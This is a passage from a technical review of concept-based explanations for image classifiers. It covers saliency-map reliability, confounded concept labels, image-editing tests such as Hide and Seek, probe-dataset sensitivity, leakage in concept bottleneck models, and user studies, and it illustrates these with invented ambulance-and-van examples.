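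They also tested whether misleading reference images would affect the labels. They replaced 5 of the 25 reference images for an attribute with images of birds that lacked it but shared some other attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the first attribute in 23.2% of new birds that had only the second, compared with 19.8% of those that had neither. This difference could be due to chance, which suggests that GPT-4.1 mostly followed the name of the attribute. But only 293 of the birds tested had just the second attribute, so the true increase could still be as large as about eight percentage points. The test also paired attributes at random, so it provides little evidence about things that nearly always occur together, such as ambulances and flashing lights.

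### What people still have to do

An AI model can produce a first list of concepts and fill in most of the table. People still have to decide whether the classifier *should* use a concept. An AI model can suggest that water is a poor reason to recognize a shark, but whether it is depends on where the developer plans to use the classifier. In specialized fields, an expert also has to confirm that the terms fit.

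The studies above also use human judgements to evaluate the automatic ones. Noisy human labels, like those in CUB, therefore limit what anyone can learn about AI models. A small set of careful expert labels would be more useful for evaluation than a large set of hasty ones.

A developer who uses automatic labels should have a person check some of them for every concept that looks important. Each class should be checked separately, because errors that correlate with the class are the most harmful. In the example above, 60 of the 135 "light" labels on ambulances are false, so a person who checks 20 of the 135 at random should find about nine errors.

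## Does a link between a concept and a prediction show that the classifier used the concept?

Even perfect labels can produce a wrong explanation, because things that appear together in photographs all become linked to the prediction, whether or not the classifier uses them. Suppose a classifier predicts "ambulance" whenever a vehicle has stripes and "van" whenever it has none, and ignores everything else. In an invented sample of 300 photographs, half of the vehicles have stripes, and most of those also have a flashing light:

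| | Light | No light | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 135 | 15 | always "ambulance" |
| No stripes | 15 | 135 | always "van" |

The light has a Cramér's V of 0.80 with the prediction, so it would rank near the top of any list of concepts. But among the striped vehicles, the classifier predicts "ambulance" for all 135 with a light and all 15 without one, so the light makes no difference. The link between the light and the prediction is due to confounding, because the stripe determines the prediction and tends to appear with the light.

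An analyst can discover the mistake by looking only at striped vehicles, as above, but this requires reliable stripe labels. If workers overlooked the stripes on 40 of the 150 ambulances, "stripe" would have a V of 0.76 and rank below the light. Comparing only images with the same entry under "stripe" would no longer help much. Among the 190 vehicles without a stripe label, about 36 of the 40 ambulances would have a light, compared with only 15 of the 150 vans, so the light would still seem to matter.

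### The saliency map as a safeguard

SECA guards against this error with saliency maps, since workers label a light only if the map highlights it. A perfect map of this classifier would never highlight a light, so the "light" column would contain only zeros. But the method is only as faithful as the map. If the highlighting spilled over from the stripe to the light in just 45 of the ambulances and in no vans, "light" would have a V of 0.42, well above the researchers' cutoff of 0.2.

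The coats beside the planted text in SECA's tests are a likely example of spillover. People labelled a coat in 13% of the women's photographs and 2% of the men's. Balayn and colleagues suggest that such concepts are either noise from the maps or features that the classifier uses occasionally, but their table can't show which.

Researchers dispute how good the maps are. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two randomization tests that influenced Soilis's choice of SmoothGrad. When the classifier's weights were randomized, the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier.

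SmoothGrad passed, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that its map became a noisy drawing of the edges rather than complete noise. A worker might recognize a roof light in such a drawing and label it, even though the network had learned nothing.

Later work gives reasons to put less weight on either passing or failing these tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random noise gets excellent scores, because two maps of noise never resemble each other. Gradient maps are fairly noisy, which helps them pass. When they instead blurred the highlighted regions and measured how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat three gradient methods. LRP is one of the two alternatives that Soilis had rejected, but this comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

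A method can also fail because of the images. Most ImageNet photographs show one object in the middle, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight that object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the first kind of object. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed.

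### When the map highlights something the classifier ignores

An auditor needs to know whether a map produces false alarms. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They trained some classifiers on normal images and others on images in which one class carried an added signal, such as a hospital tag. To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images of other classes and checked that the classifier assigned more than 85% of them to the class that had carried the signal in training. For the normal classifiers, this figure had to be below 10%.

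They then made SmoothGrad maps of tagged images and compared each with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Task | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

By this measure, the maps pointed to the tag almost as much when the classifier didn't use it. This matters for SECA because its main tests used date stamps, which stand out from a photograph much like a tag. Those tests show that people label a stamp when the classifier relies on it, but not that they would leave it unlabelled when the classifier doesn't.

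The similarity measure can give noise almost the same score as a perfect explanation. When *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied it to artificial explanations of simple shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect maps scored 1. As an alternative test, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 classifiers that relied on a planted signal and 100 that didn't, then trained another program to tell from an explanation which kind of classifier had produced it. With heatmaps, the program was right 80% of the time for a planted square and 72% for noise added to the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. So the maps contain information about what a classifier relies on, but Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't see it. This matters for SECA because its table includes only what workers can see and name.

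In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median rating with SmoothGrad was 3, whether or not participants knew which signals to look for. Only people who knew the possible signals and saw TCAV scores rejected these classifiers, with a median rating of 2. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms. But if nobody tested the planted signal as a concept, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal it.

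Combining many saliency maps may reveal more than looking at them one by one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) presents a table much like SECA's, except that a program outlines the named regions and records the average saliency in each. This method detected accidental patterns that appeared in only a small fraction of the images, but it can't detect a pattern that appears in none of them. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier had learned to recognize sheep by a red patch and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A saliency map of that photograph can't show the reason for the error, because the patch isn't there.

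Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested three saliency methods on 1,345 mammogram views with cancer. In 94 to 99% of views, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the classifier's score more than removing the least highlighted ones, so the maps were not arbitrary. But their quality differed between groups of patients. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the tumour in 58% of views of less dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. Differences between the cases, mainly in the type of lesion, accounted for about half or more of the gaps Jaheen measured. A similar difference between classes would distort SECA's results. For example, if maps pick out lights more easily on ambulances than on vans, part of the V for "light" comes from the mapping method.

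Checking whether a map marks the right object doesn't show whether the classifier used that object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a classifier may rely on the object's surroundings, in which case a faithful map will mark those instead.

### Changing the picture

A more direct test is to remove the light from a photograph, leave everything else as it was, and run the classifier again. Goyal and colleagues (2019) defined the average result of such changes as the causal concept effect:

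$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, for example 1 for "ambulance" and 0 for "van", and $do(C = 1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the picture rather than selecting pictures that already contain it. In the invented sample, the classifier predicts "ambulance" for 90% of the vehicles that have a light and 10% of those that don't, a difference of 0.8. Adding or removing lights changes no predictions, so their causal effect is 0. Adding or removing stripes changes every prediction, so their effect is 1.

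The completeness score described by Yeh and colleagues can't replace this test, because it measures only how much information the concepts contain. Suppose the striped vehicles are the ambulances, so that the classifier is always right. Someone who knows only whether a vehicle has a light can then predict the class of 270 of the 300 vehicles, or 90%, and the completeness of "light" is (90 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.8. The calculation allows a flexible program to translate concept scores back into activations, and this program can learn to turn "light" into "stripe", so concepts the classifier doesn't use can still get a high score.

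### Hide and Seek

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate the removal of concepts. The user provides a phrase, such as "smiling", a collection of unlabelled images, and access to the classifier's outputs. SigLIP, a vision-language model, selects the 50 images that best fit the phrase and compares the phrase with each small patch of these images. The program then hides the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is about 7% of all patches. The effect on one image is the drop in the predicted probability:

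$$\text{effect} = M(x) - M(\tilde x)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the image with the concept hidden. If hiding the mouth lowers the probability of "male" from 0.9 to 0.6, smiling has an effect of 0.3 on that image.

For a global score, the program averages these effects and divides the result by their standard deviation. This lowers the rank of concepts whose results are erratic because of errors, such as SigLIP finding the wrong region, but also of concepts that the classifier uses only in some images. A concept that lowers the probability by about 0.1 in every image, with a standard deviation of 0.05, scores 2. One that lowers it by 0.8 in a fifth of the images and has no effect in the others scores only 0.5, although its average effect is larger (0.16) and an auditor would probably want it ranked first.

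Tokas and colleagues compared the scores with reference values for three networks, using photographs of celebrities and everyday scenes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and the reference values rank the concepts in the same order.

| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| TCAV | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck models | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.21 |

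Hide and Seek did best for every network, but its agreement with the reference values is weak for everyday scenes. The comparison also favours Hide and Seek, because the researchers obtained those values with nearly the same procedure, blacking out each concept and recording the drop in probability. TCAV measures how the class score responds to a tiny change in the activations, so it might not produce the same ranking even if it worked perfectly.

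Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second test with a planted shortcut. They added a block, in a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a classifier at each of the 11 levels. The more a classifier relies on the block, the less it should depend on real concepts such as hair or glasses. The average effect that Hide and Seek assigned to real concepts fell accordingly, with a correlation of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither significant. This is better evidence because the researchers controlled the shortcut. But it concerns only the average over all concepts, so it doesn't show that the method ranks individual concepts correctly.

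Some of the concept labels were also faulty. For everyday scenes, TCAV and the bottleneck models learn concepts from a version of the Broden collection that other researchers had repackaged as cropped images. While looking for weaknesses in SigLIP, Tokas and colleagues inspected the concepts it recognized worst and found that the example images for 27 of the 170 concepts were wrong, including those for "beak", "clock", "eye" and "mouth". They dropped these concepts from their comparison, but there may be other errors because they inspected only the worst performers. A concept activation vector trained on such images would have a misleading name.

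### How an edited image can mislead

Hiding a concept also adds something to the picture. If a black rectangle replaces a flashing light, the prediction may change because of the rectangle, since the classifier's training images probably had no black rectangles on vehicles. A filling can also fail to remove the concept. Blurring usually preserves a region's average colour, so a blurred orange stripe is still orange, and a black filling hardly changes dark hair. Hide and Seek tries seven fillings and keeps the one that removes the concept best according to SigLIP, but the classifier under study may react differently.

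*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much it matters what replaces the removed parts of an image. The researchers removed patches of breast MRI scans in the order given by six kinds of saliency map and recorded the classifier's average confidence, where a lower value means a better map. When they replaced the patches with black, the maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. The classifier was apparently reacting to the black patches themselves. The researchers then excluded the removed patches from the network's computation, which is possible in a vision transformer. The best maps then scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The ranking of the maps also depended on what replaced the patches.

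Jaheen used a control that would also work for concepts. To test whether a classifier relied on a tumour, he filled it in from the surrounding tissue, then did the same to up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Subtracting the average drop for these regions from the drop for the tumour removes most of the effect of the editing itself. For the ambulance, an auditor could compare the effect of covering the light with that of covering an equally large piece of plain bodywork.

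A control region doesn't help if the edit removes more than the concept. When Tokas and colleagues applied Hide and Seek to ten captioning models, hiding a tie lowered nine models' confidence in male words. The tie may be the reason, but the hidden patches could also include a collar or part of a suit. The method also can't test concepts that have no location in the image, such as the lighting of a scene.

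Removing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that the classifier uses. Suppose it predicts "ambulance" if the image contains a stripe *or* a cross. On a vehicle with both, removing only one doesn't change the prediction, so each would seem irrelevant, even though removing both does change it. An auditor would have to test combinations, and a table like SECA's could suggest which concepts occur together often enough to be worth testing.

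### Concepts inside the network

A concept bottleneck model uses its concept scores by design, but the scores may depend on something other than the named concept. If someone trained a bottleneck model on the 300 vehicles above, its detector for "light" could respond to stripes and still be right for 270 of them. The explanation "light" would then be wrong for the same reason as in SECA's table.

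A second problem is leakage, where a score contains information about the class beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose every vehicle in the training set has a visible wheel, so the correct score for "wheel" is always 1. During training, the network could learn to output 0.95 for striped vehicles and 0.85 for the rest. Both values count as "wheel present", and anyone who checks the wheel detector will find it flawless. Yet the final step can read the stripe from the difference:

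$$\text{ambulance score} = 10 \times \text{wheel} - 9$$

This gives 0.5 for striped vehicles and −0.5 for the others, so a threshold of zero separates the classes perfectly. The explanation would be that the classifier recognizes ambulances by their wheels. Changing the wheel score by hand would seem to confirm this, because the prediction does depend on that score.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, because all the wheel scores would become 1. Rounding would not correct a light detector that responds to stripes. Information about the class can also enter through the training labels, as in De Santis and colleagues' experiment with phrases such as "bird pizza".

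Another weakness of bottleneck models that imitate an existing classifier is that they may reach the same predictions in a different way. In the shortcut test by Tokas and colleagues, when every training image contained the coloured block, one such model gave its largest weights to real facial features. The classifier it was imitating performed very poorly without the block, so that classifier could hardly have been using those features.

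Bottleneck models therefore need the same experiments on images as other classifiers. A developer can cover the wheels and check that the wheel score falls, then remove the stripe and check that the wheel score stays the same. In the example above, the second test would expose the leak, because the wheel score would drop from 0.95 to 0.85 with the wheels unchanged.

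## How far do the chosen images, labels and words shape the explanation?

Network Dissection and TCAV need images labelled with concepts. A classifier's training images rarely have such labels, so researchers use a probe dataset, a separate collection of labelled images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters by explaining the same classifier with two different ones.

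### One classifier, two sets of images

The classifier sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both belong to the Broden collection and have labels for objects and their parts. For each dataset, the researchers looked for a weighted sum of concepts that reproduced the classifier's predictions, with a penalty to keep the number of concepts low. These concepts had the largest weights:

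| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

A developer who had only Pascal might conclude that the classifier recognizes hockey arenas by toys and roads.

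Network Dissection was just as sensitive. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. For example, unit 239 was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. A unit's label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold in the other, which suggests that most of these units weren't simply responding to both things. Some labels also barely passed the threshold. Unit 257 scored 0.042 for "tent" with ADE20k, compared with 0.279 for "bus" with Pascal.

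For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from ADE20k and one from Pascal, and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was about 0.08, while the similarity of two random directions in 512 dimensions typically differs from 0 by about 0.04. Yet each vector detected its concept well in its own dataset. An image with the concept scored higher than one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

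If a concept affects several activations, two nearly unrelated directions can both detect it. Suppose dogs raise two activations equally. In one dataset, sofas are common and also raise the second activation, so the linear classifier learns to rely on the first, and the vector for "dog" is (1, 0). In the other dataset, grass is common and raises the first activation, so the vector is (0, 1). If the gradient for some class is (0.5, −0.3), the TCAV sensitivity to "dog" is 0.5 with the first vector and −0.3 with the second. An analyst would conclude that dogs raise or lower the class score depending on which dataset was used.

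Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in how often concepts occur are the cause. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Since they used 60% of each dataset for fitting, they had roughly 730 dog images from Pascal and 60 from ADE20k. Rare scenes cause a similar problem. Pascal probably contains few images that the classifier labels as hockey arenas, so a toy in a handful of them could be enough to put "plaything" in the explanation.

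Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how much rare concepts increase the uncertainty. One common score for a unit's label is the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. The margin of error for this score is at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

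where $n$ is the number of images, $\rho$ is the share that contain the concept, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true error is larger. With a risk of 5%, the margin for "dog" is 0.04 in Pascal and 0.14 in ADE20k, even though ADE20k has almost twice as many images. If a method picks the best of 1,000 concepts, the margins have to be about 1.7 times as wide, because a wrong concept has more chances to score well by luck.

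The researchers also suggest that an analyst draw 100 new samples from the probe dataset, allowing repeats, use each sample to name the unit, and report the set of names that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. In their test, Network Dissection's names were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, which included "fostering" and "bibliographic". This check guarantees a minimum probability that the set contains the right name, but only if that name is on the word list and fits clearly better than the others.

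This check would not have revealed the hockey arena problem, which takes a second dataset to detect, because every new sample from Pascal still consists of Pascal images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* cites a similar finding for the language model BERT, where units that seemed to have a clear meaning in one dataset appeared to do something completely different in another. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training images, but they acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels.

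### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet" suggests that the classifier detects the toilet and infers the bathroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore checked whether networks can detect such concepts. They ran the probe images through a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier for each concept to the resulting activations. They then compared how well these classifiers detected their concepts with how well the scene classifier recognized its own classes.

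They measured success by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked all images by the detector's score, took the share of correct images from the top of the ranking down to each correct image, and averaged these shares. Because rare things are harder to pick out, they adjusted the results as if each concept and scene occurred in one image out of 365. The median average precision was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For the bird photographs in CUB, with an assumed frequency of one in 200, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

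These figures look worse than they are, because a smaller share of detections is correct when the object is rare. Suppose a detector finds 80% of toilets and raises a false alarm in 5% of images without one. If half of the images contain a toilet, 94% of its detections are correct. If only one in 365 does, 4% of the same detector's detections are correct. The gap between concepts and classes remains, since the researchers adjusted both in the same way.

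They then looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten random scenes, using an explanation method that splits a prediction into concept directions and a remainder. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and all five of their concepts scored lower, from "toilet" (39.9%) to "screen door" (9.6%). If the classifier recognizes bathrooms in which it can't detect the toilet, it must be using something else, such as tiles or the layout of the room. "Toilet" may then be in the explanation only because bathrooms usually have one.

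Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easily learnable. This is a useful warning but too strict as a rule, because a classifier can combine weak clues into a reliable prediction. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With fifteen such clues, it is right 95% of the time. A classifier could therefore recognize kitchens reliably from stoves, cabinets and refrigerators that it detects poorly.

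The comparison is also uneven because the scene scores come from a network trained to recognize scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers fitted to another network's activations, often with few examples. The researchers also tried activations from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference, which partly addresses this problem. But a linear classifier can still miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way.

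An easily detected concept is not necessarily a good explanation. "Binder" was easier to detect than the scene "art gallery" (42.6% against 27.4%), but it is hard to see why binders would identify an art gallery. Low learnability is best treated as a reason to edit the images and see whether the prediction changes.

### When the labels describe the species

The low figure for the birds may partly reflect bad labels. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the crowd workers who labelled them also rated how certain they were of each answer. Most researchers who train bottleneck models use a processed version with 112 attributes, where a majority vote decides which attributes a species has and every photograph of that species gets the same labels.

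*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species labels with the workers' labels for individual photographs. The two agreed for about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rose to just 84% when only the answers workers were most certain about were counted, roughly 55% of the total, so hesitant workers are not the main cause of the disagreement.

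The researchers identify three causes of disagreement between the workers' labels and the species labels. Some attributes are not visible, for example because a branch hides the legs. The vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Workers also make mistakes, and some labelled the body and tail in a photograph that shows only the head. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked as present an attribute that the species label listed as absent.

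This makes near-perfect concept accuracy better evidence that a model recognizes the species than that it detects the concepts. A standard bottleneck model in the audit matched 94.8% of the species labels, but a model that reported exactly what the workers saw would match only about 82%. To do better, a model has to give the typical leg colour even when the legs are hidden. A model that recognizes the species could look up all 112 labels correctly without examining any of the attributes.

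The workers' mistakes lower the 82%, so it is not an exact limit. If they erred at random 10% of the time, the species labels would match what is actually visible in 90% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). With an error rate of about 14%, the true match would be about 95%, and the bottleneck model's accuracy would no longer be suspicious by itself.

Better evidence comes from checking which part of the photograph produces each concept score. Saralajew and colleagues built a network that computes each score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see which patch was decisive. When they trained it on the species labels, the decisive patch was close to the right body part for 80% of the head concepts they tested but only 18% of the body concepts. With the workers' labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head is usually the best clue to the species, so the network trained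 on species labels had learned to predict body colour from the head.

They also checked how well the labels alone identify a species. A program given only the workers' labels for a photograph named the right species 37.5% of the time, while the standard bottleneck model was right 72.6% of the time when trained on species labels. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since an image shows shades of colour that a yes-or-no label omits. But some of it comes from leakage and from cues elsewhere in the image. In one version of their network, concept scores computed from the whole image gave 72% accuracy, compared with 43% for scores computed from small patches.

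### Patterns without a name

Even perfect labels cover only what people have words for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that analysts can test only for concepts they can define precisely enough to collect examples. An ambulance classifier might respond to the way reflective tape scatters light, or to the sharpness of the edge between two colours, but a person labelling that region would probably call it a "stripe".

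Hewitt and colleagues, who propose new words for machine concepts, describe how researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters. People can therefore learn at least some machine concepts that they have no words for.

New words are also meant to counter confirmation bias. In 2017, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with an M for "machine". Similarly, a developer could write "stripe$_M$" until someone has checked whether the model's concept includes roof racks. This discourages hasty interpretation, but the developer still has to find out what the concept covers.

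There may also be patterns for which a new word would not help. Hewitt and colleagues say people will remain unable to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. People can't learn when to use a word for a pattern they can't perceive.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent each word, using example answers with some property, such as brevity or flattery. When they used the new words in requests, the model's answers moved on average 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the examples. They then asked the model to describe each word, and used its description in the request instead. This worked nearly as well on average (83%), but not for every concept.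 For answers that often contain the word "like", the new word achieved 103% and the description only 32%.

Some of the model's descriptions worked on language models but would be unclear to people. The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened another language model's answers, but few people would guess this meaning. So if researchers have one AI model name a classifier's concepts and another test the names, they should also check that people understand them.

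An ordinary image classifier can't learn a new word in this way because it doesn't take text as input. The closest equivalent is to give an invented name to a group of image crops, such as those from CRAFT, and let people learn its meaning from the crops.

### The case for a fixed vocabulary

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, by Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), takes the opposite approach and has experts choose the words in advance. Entomologists already have terms for identifying bees and rules for combining those terms. A green metallic sweat bee, for example, has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. Experts can easily check an explanation in these terms, and beginners can learn from it.

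Their method, FLUENT, trains a detector for each concept and looks for the expert rule that best fits the detectors' results and the classifier's prediction, taking into account how often each is wrong. In a simplified example, "green bee" requires a body that isn't fuzzy and "bumblebee" requires a fuzzy one, and both kinds of body are equally common. The classifier predicts "green bee", which it does for 90% of green bees and 5% of bumblebees. But the detector reports a fuzzy body, which it does for 80% of fuzzy bees and 10% of others. The scores are

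$$\text{green bee: } 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.045, \qquad \text{bumblebee: } 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

FLUENT selects the rule for the green bee with a confidence of 0.045/0.065 = 0.69, treating the detector's output as probably wrong. It then highlights the concepts the rule requires. For a concept that must be absent, such as a fuzzy body, it shows a picture of another bee that has one.

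Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 networks on 600 photographs of three groups of bees. For every network, the selected rule implied the correct group less often than the classifier predicted it, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. For one classifier that was 99.7% accurate, the selected rules were right 85.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.967. As in the processed version of CUB, all bees in a group had the same concept labels, so the test doesn't show whether the concepts were visible in each photograph. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations with users.

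The FLUENT paper states that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. If the classifier recognized green bees by the flowers they visit, FLUENT would still explain the prediction by the green head and thorax. This may be acceptable for teaching someone to identify bees, but it would mislead an auditor. A fixed list is more useful for explaining why an image belongs to a class than for explaining why the classifier put it there.

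### What free labelling changes

SECA avoids some of these problems because its workers label images from the task the classifier performs. A developer who wants to explain a hockey arena can use photographs of hockey arenas instead of relying on a general collection to contain enough of them. The workers also describe each image separately, so they don't label a hidden leg just because the species normally has one. They can also name things that no expert would have listed.

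The results still depend on the sample. In the earlier example with 150 ambulances and 150 vans, "light" had a Cramér's V of 0.62. If the sample had contained 30 ambulances and 270 vans, and the share of each class marked with lights had stayed the same, V would have been 0.54. A developer who compares two classifiers should therefore use the same images for both, and repeat the analysis if the classifier will be used on different kinds of photographs.

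SECA also can't show whether the classifier can detect a concept. A worker who sees a highlighted cross writes "cross", even if the network responds only to a blue patch. The developer could test this by using the workers' labels as examples for a concept activation vector. If a linear classifier can't separate crosses from other blue patches using the network's activations, the label "cross" is probably too specific.

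Workers' vocabulary also limits free labelling. Because Balayn and colleagues require an entity type for every box, a worker who can't identify a texture has to name the object it is on. If workers could mark a region as unnameable, the developer would at least know that something is missing, and could then group these regions by their activations and look for a common pattern.

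## Do concept explanations help people understand a classifier?

Balayn and colleagues judged for themselves whether SECA's explanations were informative. They didn't test the explanations on users with a task, such as deciding whether a classifier was ready for use. User studies of other concept-based methods measure four different outcomes: whether people like an explanation, can name what it shows, can predict the classifier's output, and can find the classifier's faults. Someone might like the explanation "flashing light and stripe" and find both in the photograph, but be unable to predict what the classifier would do with an ambulance that has neither.

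The evidence so far shows that people like concept explanations and can recognize well-made concepts. It is mixed on whether concepts help people predict a classifier's output, and weak on whether concepts help people find faults that nobody has pointed out.

### Liking an explanation and recognizing its concepts

Ten people without expertise in deep learning, nine of them computer science students, tried *ConceptExplainer*, the interactive tool built on ACE. In sessions of about 86 minutes, they looked for concepts that made sense, compared similar classes such as police vans and ambulances, and then explored freely. Most rated the tool easy to use and understand. But the study had no comparison group, so participants might have learned just as much by browsing the photographs.

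The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. Some groups of image patches had no common theme, and participants got stuck trying to interpret them. One participant asked why the lettering "police" counted against the class "police van", but the tool offered no explanation. Two others noticed that photographs of tigers in the data were mislabelled "tiger cat", one of them because a concept for that class showed tiger stripes.

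He, Balayn and colleagues (2022), in *It Is like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, tried to make concept explanations easier for laypeople by adding analogies from everyday knowledge. The analogy in the title, for example, could convey that an object is out of place in a scene. The researchers collected 600 analogies from 100 crowd workers and had experts assess them. Analogies that did better on the researchers' quality criteria also seemed more helpful to the experts. Nobody used the analogies to do a task, so this is evidence only about perceived helpfulness. How well people understood the analogies varied with their experience. If an explanation is wrong, an analogy could do harm by making the mistake easier to remember.

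The survey about the Deep Reveal game also measured opinions, and respondents considered labelled maps more informative than unlabelled ones. Recognition is easier to measure objectively. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues compared HU-MCD, a method from 2025, with ACE and with MCD, which HU-MCD builds on. HU-MCD divides images with a general-purpose segmentation model and groups the segments by their activations. The 41 participants saw an image with one highlighted region and had to choose which of five groups of pictures showed the same concept. They also marked which groups they could recognize and described each of these in one or two words.

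| Method | Correct matches | Recognizable groups | Recognizable groups with a description of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

The last column leaves out groups that a participant described in the same words as another group. This lowers MCD's result the most, because many of its groups were recognizable but looked alike. With HU-MCD, different people also described the same group in more similar terms.

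Participants matched pictures with pictures and predicted nothing about the classifier, although the paper calls the share of correct matches "prediction accuracy". A method could get a perfect score with concepts that the classifier ignores. Elisha and colleagues used the same task in their survey on ConEx, so it has the same limitation.

Fel and colleagues tested the coherence of CRAFT's concepts by showing people five image crops and asking them to find the one that belonged to another concept. Machine learning experts succeeded in 70% of cases and laypeople in 61%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. For the narrower concepts that CRAFT produced by splitting broader ones, these figures rose to 75% and 67%, although the improvement was statistically significant only for laypeople.

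### Predicting what the classifier will do

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new image. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) built a test on this idea and applied it to six saliency methods with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's prediction and an explanation for each, then predicted its output for seven new images.

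The new images come without explanations, because an explanation can give away the answer. If a map were red for huskies and blue for wolves, people would predict every output correctly and learn nothing about the classifier. One comparison group sees no explanations. Another sees maps of whatever stands out in the picture, drawn by a program that doesn't use the classifier, to test whether any extra picture would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention. In the husky and wolf task, half of the classifier's predictions are wrong, so someone who just names the animal gets half of the answers right.

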